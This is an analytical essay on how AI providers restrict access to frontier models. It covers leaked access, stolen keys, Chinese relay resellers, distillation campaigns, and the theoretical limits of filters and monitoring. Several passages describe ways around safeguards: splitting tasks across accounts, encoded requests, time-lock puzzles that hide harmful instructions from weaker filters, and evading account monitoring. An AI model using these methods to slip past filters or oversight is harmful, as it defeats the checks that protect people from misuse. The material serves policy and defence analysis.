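A handful of people outside Glasswing began using Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, relays Bloomberg's account that they belonged to a private Discord chat group and that one was a contractor for Anthropic. They used the model continuously for the next two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April.

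Anthropic confirmed to Bloomberg only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The access had ended by 28 April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), says Anthropic reported that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control. It gives the number of intruders as three, based on published reports.

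According to Bloomberg, the group did not use the model for cyberattacks, but people with worse intentions would have had the same two weeks of access. The episode also shows that choosing partners carefully is not enough. The outsiders got in through a supplier that had been given access for other reasons, not because Anthropic had approved the wrong company.

David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak had been nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 people can reach a model and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, deliberately or by mistake. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86%. With 8,000 people it is over 99.9%. A leak through one contractor is weak evidence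 for Lindner's other conclusion, that China must already have gained access.

Some evidence suggests that the restrictions on Mythos have mostly worked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos-class models. But Anthropic can report only what it notices, and it chose these cases because they were notable or new.

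### Stolen keys and the Storm-2139 case

Thieves can also use the accounts of customers whose only mistake was handling a key carelessly. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. In December 2024 it sued ten unknown people in a federal court in Virginia, and it later named the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' credentials exposed online, used them to get into AI services, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

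Microsoft divided the group into people who built the tools, people who adapted and sold them, and people who used them to make images. The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. Members of the group then began blaming one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations.

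The keys belonged to legitimate customers, so stricter vetting of applicants would not have kept the group out. Microsoft revoked the access it found and added safeguards, but it had to go to court to act against the sellers. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and added claims under the DMCA and a racketeering law. The hacking law seems to fit better than the DMCA, because most federal district courts don't treat the unauthorised use of a valid credential as circumvention under section 1201 of the DMCA.

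### The market in resold access

Resellers in China sell access to American models on a much larger scale, mostly to people whom the providers exclude because of where they live. A relay's operator gathers many accounts, gives each customer a key that works only on the relay, and forwards the requests abroad. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) reports that sellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants are in this business.

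News reports give the number of relays as either about 10,800 or 80,000, and both figures come from the security firm Team Cymru. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) says the firm confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and that its count later passed 80,000. Both are counts of servers, and one business may run many of them. *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (IANS, 2026) mentions tens of thousands of resellers, but it takes this figure from a South Korean newspaper and gives no method.

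Team Cymru's more detailed findings cover only the first 10,867 relays. These were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company accounted for more than about 11% of them, so a provider can't block them all by refusing traffic from one or two hosts. Nearly all of them ran one of two open-source programs from the same developer. The newer program's web page lists 26 sponsors, of which 15 sell access to models through relays and two sell accounts. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, adds that the firm judged the relays' purposes from a sample of 100. Some seemed to be for getting round regional bans and others for distillation.

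More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes through one cluster of 304 relays in the United States in eight days, and downloaded more than 7 terabytes. Seventeen relays sent requests directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much data as they received. Team Cymru thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying but could not see the prompts or answers. Coding agents might produce a similar ratio, because they often send much of a project and its history to get back a few lines of code.

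Most of the customers are ordinary users. Qian lists students, professors, hobbyists, software developers and companies, and says they want better tools than they can get at home. Some buy in bulk to resell. AI companies may also use relays to gather training data for rival models.

### Why resold access costs less than the original

Relays sell Claude for less than Anthropic does, although a ban on a popular product usually makes it more expensive. Qian found typical prices 70 to 90% below the official ones. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, lists ten relays with median discounts of 94% or more, and one package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), less than 2% of the list price.

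Part of the discount comes from the gap between subscription and API prices, since a relay can divide one $200 plan among several people. Relays also use promotional credits, unused allowances and educational discounts. Some of their accounts were opened with stolen payment cards, but Qian could not establish what share.

Some relays also cheat their customers by substituting a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 17 widely used services that claimed to offer the official models. Qian reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 83.82% on a medical benchmark through the official API but 37.00% through the resellers. A customer who asks for help with a single bug may never notice the difference.

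The operator can also read and keep everything that passes through the relay, including a company's private code. Several Chinese developers have said that the real profit comes from these records. Qian could not confirm how often operators sell them. Operators may therefore be funding part of the discount by selling data that belongs to their customers or their customers' employers.

The country ban does leave these customers with unreliable service, doubtful answers and less privacy, but it hasn't made the models expensive. For many people, a cheap relay is probably more convenient than an official account. The models Qian discusses, such as Opus and Sonnet, are also on general sale in other countries. A provider can check each of a few hundred approved organisations far more thoroughly than it can check millions of ordinary accounts.

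### What the provider can still see

If a relay forwards a request to Claude, Anthropic's servers still run the model and its classifiers can still block the request, though Anthropic can no longer link the request to a person. Qian therefore goes too far in arguing that the relay's operator, and not the American provider, controls how the model runs.

That loss weakens everything a provider does after the first refusal. If 50 people share an account and one of them asks for malware, banning the account also cuts off the other 49, and the person responsible can buy more access. Qian says operators can replace a banned account's capacity within hours, because separate businesses supply accounts, phone numbers and software. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies* warns that relays also spread traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious activity hard to pick out. An attacker who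 divides a task into harmless-looking parts can send each part through a different account.

Resellers have responded to stricter identity checks by finding identities that can pass them. According to Qian, agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person, and someone may later use those people's faces for fraud. IANS reports that some resellers register shell companies outside China, including in the United States, and use them to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. These companies can be properly registered even if they exist only to pass requests on.

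### Legal tools against resellers

Feldman and colleagues argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue resellers. The Storm-2139 case partly supports this, since a court helped Microsoft shut down a website and identify people in several countries. American courts could presumably also reach relays that run on rented servers in the United States, but they have much less power over a seller in Beijing. Qian notes that unregistered AI services are illegal in China too, but that the Chinese government isn't especially keen to stop its developers from using American models.

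Sanctions and export controls usually name particular companies or countries. The Atlantic Council, drawing on its research into spyware vendors, argues that such lists go out of date because owners can restructure their businesses. It recommends rules for the entire market, including subsidiaries and resellers.

Investigators can also trace payments. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but the services also accept conventional payments, including WeChat and Alipay, so losing cryptocurrency would be only an inconvenience for most of them. Chainalysis found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rose in the days after new American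 models came out, though it could not confirm why.

### Who should decide who gets access

All these programmes require someone to decide who may use the most capable models. Shevlane says an obvious criticism of structured access is that it centralises this power in AI developers. They may choose badly, especially when they make money from selling access, and there may be nobody to hold them to account.

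Shevlane replies in part that governments or independent bodies can set the rules. Governments already forbid shops from selling alcohol to children, and they could similarly tell developers what to offer and to whom. They could also require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access.

Shevlane also doubts that publishing a model would spread power. Following the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he distinguishes the freedom to use a technology from power over how others use it. If a company publishes a surveillance model, anyone is free to run it, but workers gain no say over whether their employers use it on them. Some technologies also mostly help people who already have authority. Handcuffs, for example, are easy to buy, but that hasn't given ordinary people the power to make arrests.

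The handcuffs comparison fits cybersecurity less well. Handcuffs are of little use without legal authority, but a small hospital could use a model like Mythos to find flaws in its own systems without anyone's permission. A criminal could use it too. Wider access would probably give more people real power, both to protect systems and to attack them.

The events of 2026 strengthened the objection and directed much of it at the government. The June order led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over these models but no coherent legal framework for using it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the order covered all foreign nationals, although the government's letter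 didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also suggests that an exception for widely distributed software might have exempted Anthropic from the rules.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. Whether or not he was right, customers had no published standard to judge the decision by. Shevlane's reply depends on a wider governance framework, and a government provides very little of that framework when it acts by letter or approves 20 unnamed customers.

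Shevlane suggests that developers could use their control to deny AI to governments that want it for political repression. A developer may find it hard to refuse its own government. According to ABC News, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war.

Other events make the gatekeepers look less powerful. Lawfare reports that the day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as access without borders. Customers who had lost access to Fable could download GLM-5.2 and run it themselves. But Shevlane's distinction still applies, because these customers gained no say over what anyone else did with it. Anthropic's October changes also let individual researchers apply for Mythos, though Anthropic still decides whom to accept.

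## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, made GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that customers could download while Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline. Anthropic has since accused the company of training its GLM models on Claude's answers. This kind of training, called distillation, copies some of a model's abilities into another model. The copy runs on someone else's machines, where the original provider has no classifiers, keeps no logs and can't close anyone's account. A provider's controls therefore limit how an ability is used only as long as nobody can reproduce it elsewhere.

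### How distillation works

The developer of the copy, called the student, sends a large number of requests to the original model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains the student to predict those answers one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a penalty, which depends on the probability P that the student gave each of the teacher's tokens:

penalty = −log₂ P(the token the teacher wrote | the text so far)

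If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 1/8, the penalty is 3 bits, and it falls to 1 bit once training raises that probability to 1/2. After enough training, the student writes much as the teacher would, even in reply to many questions that the developer never sent. The student would learn more from each answer if it also had the teacher's token probabilities, but the text alone is enough, so an API that withholds probabilities doesn't prevent distillation.

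A strong model can also help train a rival without writing the text that the rival imitates. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A developer can use such grades to reward its own model for better answers. Zhipu allegedly also used Claude to write tasks and filter training data.

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to competitors doing it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. One of its reasons is safety. A copy may lack the original's safeguards, because classifiers stay on the provider's server and the copy's developer can delete any refusals before training. Anthropic also reports from its own research that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general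 reasoning carries over. If so, blocking dangerous topics can't fully protect against copying. How dangerous the copy is also depends partly on whether its developer adds new safeguards.

### What Anthropic and the US government allege

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies were mostly interested in coding, tool use and reasoning through long tasks.

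Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, infrastructure and metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic said it traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details are specific enough to be credible, but Anthropic did not publish the records behind them, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

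Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of copying Claude's abilities. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes the accusation, which Anthropic made in a letter of 10 June to two US senators. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, which had seen the letter, or to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said in Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

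Anthropic's threat report of 10 September covered seven Chinese companies, including SenseTime, and gave much higher figures. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. That period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two totals can't simply be added. It attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same months and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

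The September report also describes ways of collecting answers that look much more like ordinary use. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Some of the exchanges contained passwords and confidential company documents. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts that outside services had recorded from their users. Real people wrote these requests for their own reasons, so the wording may not suggest that anyone planned to train a model on the replies.

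Anthropic's evidence about MiniMax is weaker. Anthropic says MiniMax ran a relay through a shell company. Because the relay sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and not MiniMax's own, Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect exchanges. That is suspicious, but a business that only wanted to profit from the popularity of American models might do the same.

The NSA, CISA and FBI had published their joint advisory shortly before. In it, they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of copying from GPT, Gemini and Grok models as well as Claude, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and not just a supplement, which is a much stronger claim than Anthropic makes. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows that the companies wanted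 the data, but it is weak evidence of how much of their models' ability came from it.

Some of the advisory's dates are also wrong, or at least badly presented. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period had ended and months after R1's release. DeepSeek could only have used them for later updates.

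China's foreign ministry denied the advisory's claims (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Its flat denial doesn't help much in judging the details, particularly Anthropic's claim that it traced requests to staff at named companies.

### Why a limit on each account catches little

Shevlane listed query limits among the controls that could stop people from copying a model. In the February campaigns, 16 million exchanges went through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A programmer who uses a coding agent all day can send that many requests in a week or two. But the number of exchanges per account varied widely. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges went through only hundreds of accounts, so even if there were 900, each would have averaged almost 3,800.

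Anthropic's later figures allow a rough daily rate:

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot forwarding customers' requests, over 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 |

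If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges a day, the cap would, on these averages, have affected only Alibaba's busiest period. To keep up 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. The extra accounts would have cost more, but probably not enough to stop a large company, since Anthropic had already found a single relay network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Honest programmers would often have reached the cap.

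A provider is more likely to detect copying if it compares accounts. Anthropic looks for requests about one narrow skill, with nearly the same structure, that arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are further clues. A provider can't see any of these patterns if it examines each account separately or doesn't keep records long enough to compare them. Relays make the comparison harder because they mix a lab's requests with those of unrelated customers.

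Closing accounts one at a time also achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation first, so it can act against them all at once.

### Making the answers less useful to copy

Providers can also try to reduce what a rival learns from each answer. Claude now summarises its reasoning, for much the same reason that OpenAI hides its models' original reasoning from customers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced preserved thinking, under which Claude's full reasoning stays encrypted and new API accounts can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation on which that reasoning depends. Anthropic had found that many attempts to expose the reasoning relied on such edits. It has also trained classifiers to recognise and block extraction attempts.

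Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's early estimate, made in October, of a 90 to 99% fall in harvested data was based on the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. That number was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The two ranges are equivalent, since a tenfold drop leaves 10% of the original amount and a hundredfold drop leaves 1%. The range is wide, because a distiller at one end still gets ten times as much as a distiller at the other.

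The remainder could still be substantial. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would be left, nearly as many as all three companies collected in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February. A 99% fall would leave 1.5 million, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. These comparisons give only a rough idea of scale, because exchanges and reasoning tokens are different units.

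The measure also misses several things:

- It can include only extraction that Anthropic detects. If some distillers have learned to avoid detection, the count falls even though they are still collecting data.
- It covers reasoning, but a rival can also train on finished code, ordinary answers and records of Claude using tools.
- It measures how much data distillers get and not how much worse their models become. Anthropic itself found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies had harvested.
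- The companies still have whatever they collected before the new defences.

Distillers can also go to another provider. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, because they thought their safeguards were weaker. That Zhipu gave up on Fable is some of the best evidence that a content filter can also hinder copying. But Zhipu could still collect training data from the other models, so Fable's safeguards alone didn't stop it from copying cybersecurity skills.

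Independent experiments give mixed support for altering answers to prevent copying. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine versions of three approaches, which were rewording or otherwise changing the answers, planting misleading data in them, and giving less information. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student a 7-billion-parameter one. The tests covered mathematics, programming and conversation. Most of the defences did little, even though Jiang's simulated attacker did not try to evade them. The teacher and student came from the same family of models, which may have made copying easier than it would be between Claude and a rival. *The Distillation Game* (2026) argues that researchers should test defences against students that adapt, and concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

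The US agencies nonetheless recommend that AI companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. This resembles the hidden safeguard that Anthropic withdrew from Fable 5 in June after developers called it sabotage. A provider that did this might annoy its customers and, given Jiang's results, still not protect its model.

### How much the copied answers matter

Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much of their progress depends on distillation. Anthropic wrote in February that the companies' advances depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The agencies go further, claiming that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, is more sceptical. It accepts that distillation can help a lab catch up much faster, but argues that most of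 it is fairly harmless work, such as cleaning up existing data, and that the impact of the February campaigns was "very mixed". It also describes DeepSeek's use of Claude as quite small.

The September figures weaken the last point. Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July as it had in its whole February account. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. Most of the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up text that Zhipu had already extracted.

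A convincing test would train the same student model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, and compare the results. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains, but its September report gives no figures. The accused companies would be unlikely to keep replacing thousands of banned accounts if they considered the data worthless, so distillation probably saves them time and money. They still need a capable model to train, chips and skilled engineers, and there is no good public evidence that copying matters more than these.

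Governments may respond to distillation by restricting access to models, so how much it helps rivals matters for policy. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they adopt new rules. A rule that makes every foreign customer prove their identity may not be worth the trouble if distillation saves a rival a few weeks, but it looks much more reasonable if distillation saves a year.

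Critics also accuse American AI companies of a double standard, because the companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Fortune (2026) described the February allegations as a dispute over where "industry standard practice begins". Anthropic is open to this criticism because in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

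The authors had a stronger claim than Anthropic in one respect. Copyright protects their books, but American law generally doesn't give copyright to text that a machine wrote by itself, so Anthropic relies mainly on its terms of service. But much of Anthropic's complaint is about the use of stolen payment cards, stolen API keys and false identities, which would be wrong whoever owned the answers. The charge of hypocrisy is also irrelevant to the safety concern, because a distilled model without safeguards is equally dangerous whether or not the company it was copied from has behaved well.

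### How long before an open model can do the same

Someone who wants to misuse an AI model usually doesn't care whether it was trained on Claude's answers. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists what propagandists would need to run a campaign with AI-written text: a capable model, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and a receptive audience. Usage restrictions on an API affect only access, so they matter only while propagandists can't get an equally capable open-weight model.

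The gap between open and closed models roughly measures how long an API's restrictions can delay unrestricted access to a new ability. If open models are three months behind, today's best open model does about as well as the best closed one did three months ago. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, estimated the gap at about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The leading open-weight model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was about six months behind. The difference between the two is weak evidence about the effect of distillation, because Amazon designed Ergo to be fast and cheap.

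The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). This is probably mainly because Epoch looked only at cybersecurity, while Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis that cover a broader range of abilities. An open model can be close to the best in mathematics or general coding and still be much worse at finding and exploiting software flaws. Safeguards may have contributed to the longer gap in cybersecurity, if other developers had the same trouble copying Fable's cyber skills as Zhipu did.

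The estimates were also made seven weeks apart. The gap grows while closed models improve and can shrink suddenly when someone publishes a better open one, so its size depends partly on when it is measured. Raschka compared open models with publicly available closed ones. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, and open models are presumably further behind those.

If these gaps hold for Fable 5, a closed model released on 9 June 2026, an open-weight model would match its general ability around early September and its cybersecurity ability in December or January. The gaps are averages from the recent past, so the real dates could easily differ by months. If Anthropic's new defences work as well as it says and distillation is as important as the US agencies believe, the gap should widen in 2027. If it changes little, that would favour the sceptics' view, although distillers could also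 have moved to other providers or found new ways to extract data.

The value of the delay depends on the task. Open models have been able to write passable spam for years, so keeping a stronger spam writer behind an API delays spammers very little, however far ahead the best closed models are. For advanced hacking, six months would let the organisations with access to Mythos find and repair many flaws, and those repairs would still protect them after an open model caught up. But while a game publisher that uses Denuvo earns much of its revenue before the game is cracked, most of the harm from an open-weight hacking model would come after its release, when nobody could withdraw it.

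## What a request does not reveal about its purpose

A provider that keeps rivals from copying its model still has to decide which requests to answer, and it often can't tell from the text of a request what the user plans to do with the answer. A company's security team and a criminal may use the same words to ask for flaws in the same program.

A better classifier will catch more harmful requests if they look different from harmless ones. Otherwise, the provider needs other information, such as who the user is, what else they have asked, or where the answer ends up.

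### Why a phishing email looks like any other email

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, described this problem in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into revealing a password or installing malware. The email might remind an employee of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker never has to show it to the model. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails at all.

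Their other examples work similarly. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general biology questions, such as how to keep cells alive in a laboratory. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones, so a model that never wrote anything false could still be very useful to a propagandist.

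They allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that the model can't tell whether the person consented. A developer can prevent such images only by making the model refuse all nudity. Many developers accept that restriction, though hardly any would accept a model that refused to write emails.

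Given the trade-off that Anderljung and Hazell describe, a filter that blocks misuse and legitimate use equally is worth using only if the misuse does more total harm than the legitimate use does good. The harm may well outweigh the good for nude images, but it can't for email.

The argument is strongest for phishing and weaker for tasks that few honest people request, such as writing ransomware. It may also be too pessimistic about biology. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist, and Anthropic came close to doing so when it launched Fable 5. But its retrained classifier later allowed most of the questions that had been blocked. If it still catches the dangerous ones, the text of a request reveals more about its purpose than the essay implies.

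Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor see some use in training models to refuse. They mainly want more effort to go into defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious links.

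Anderljung and Hazell agree that later defences can usually take more facts into account. They cite an estimate that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in blocking it. But they favour restricting the model itself when the harm is severe and later defences are poor. For example, there is no way to screen a city's air for a new toxin as a spam filter screens email for phishing.

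### What theory says about a perfect filter

Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that some of these limits would remain no matter how good filters became. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a filter as a rule that passes permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text with something permitted, such as a refusal. It focuses on filters that judge what a text means, not just which words it contains.

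Glukhov and colleagues' first result follows from Rice's theorem, known since the 1950s. No algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves in some specified way, unless all programs do or none do. So no filter can always tell whether a program acts as malware. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. Antivirus companies have worked under much the same limitation for decades, and their products are useful though imperfect.

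The second result covers texts of limited length. If a text is forbidden, a coded version of it should be forbidden too, provided the recipient can decode it. But the filter has no information about which codes the recipient can decode, so any innocent-looking text might be a forbidden one in code. A filter that applied this rule consistently would have to permit every text or none. The proof assumes that the model can reliably apply whatever code the user describes, which the models of 2023 often couldn't do. It also sets an extreme standard, since a filter can fail it and still stop nearly everyone who asks for something forbidden in plain language.

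Glukhov and colleagues also point out that someone who knows how the parts of a task fit together can request them in separate, harmless-looking conversations. Their argument would still hold if those conversations were with different companies' models.

One recommendation is to borrow from computer security, which has long had to manage problems it can't solve completely. A provider can control who has access and monitor what users do. It can also accept only approved inputs and return only approved outputs, which makes a guarantee possible but turns the model into little more than a large lookup table.

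Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that has less computing time than the model it protects. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The maker of one standard puzzle multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and asks for:

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

This is the remainder when *r* is squared *t* times and the result is divided by *n*. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, but the maker can use the primes to take a shortcut. If *t* is 1,000,000 and *n* has 2,048 binary digits, the solver needs a million squarings, while the maker needs only about 3,000 multiplications.

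Ball and colleagues describe a model that can find a puzzle hidden in an innocent-looking prompt, solve it, and follow the harmful instruction inside. A much faster filter can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one. Filters are usually smaller than the models they protect, because a filter as powerful as the model would cost as much to run and would itself need to be trustworthy.

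The proof shows that such a model could exist, not that any company's model works this way. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may seem contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a flaw in the Ethereum blockchain's contracts that thieves used in 2016 to take more than $60 million. A second result, about filters that check answers, holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but it relies on an artificial standard of harm that neither can consult.

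They conclude that filters can't guarantee safety without access to the model's internal workings. Fable 5's first-stage check reads the model's internal activations, so the proof doesn't cover it, though the check may still be unreliable.

Ball and colleagues recommend improving the model's judgement, while Narayanan and Kapoor recommend adding more defences outside the model. The two recommendations address different problems. A model with excellent judgement could refuse a hidden instruction once it had decoded it, but that judgement wouldn't reveal where the link in an email leads.

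### What an account reveals over time

A provider can look at many requests together instead of judging each one separately. Narayanan and Kapoor consider misuse much easier to identify afterwards, because an investigator can examine hundreds of requests from one account. The attack itself may also provide evidence, for example if posts in a disinformation campaign match text that the model wrote. Anderljung and Hazell suggest investigating users who repeatedly produce suspicious material. They add that providers should keep some details of their methods private, since users who know how they are monitored can avoid detection, much as drivers can slow down for speed cameras they know about.

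Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be routine, but together they may suggest an attack.

An invented example shows how much an account's request history can help. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and each account sends 20 requests. The attackers disguise their requests well, so the classifier flags only 30% of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's requests.

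- If the provider investigates every account whose first request triggers a flag, it finds about 30 attackers among 10,000 innocent users.
- If it investigates only accounts with at least five flags in 20 requests, it finds about 76 attackers and one or two innocent users.

This wrongly assumes that false alarms fall randomly. Suppose that 1,000 of the innocent accounts belong to security professionals whose requests look just like the attackers'. About 760 of them will also reach five flags, and only about one in 11 investigated accounts will belong to an attacker. Monitoring over time is very good at finding people who do security work, but the provider needs something else, such as a vetting programme or a call to the customer, to find out which of them have permission.

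The public evidence comes mostly from the providers. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers' individual tasks looked harmless. Anthropic noticed their sustained activity, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse in the preceding months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of it involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect unless the provider can compare current activity with that customer's usual activity.

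These accounts show that monitoring sometimes works, but not how often. Anthropic's September post doesn't give a detection rate, and a provider can't count the attacks it never noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for anyone to judge their monitoring, and that complaint still seems fair.

### What zero retention takes away

An AI provider can look back over an account's history only if the history has been kept. Many businesses don't want the provider to keep it, often for good reasons. A law firm has to protect privileged documents, and a drug company may have to restrict who sees its safety reports. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore offer approved customers zero data retention, under which they don't keep prompts and answers after processing them.

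OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately. Zero retention therefore removes much of a provider's advantage over a simple filter.

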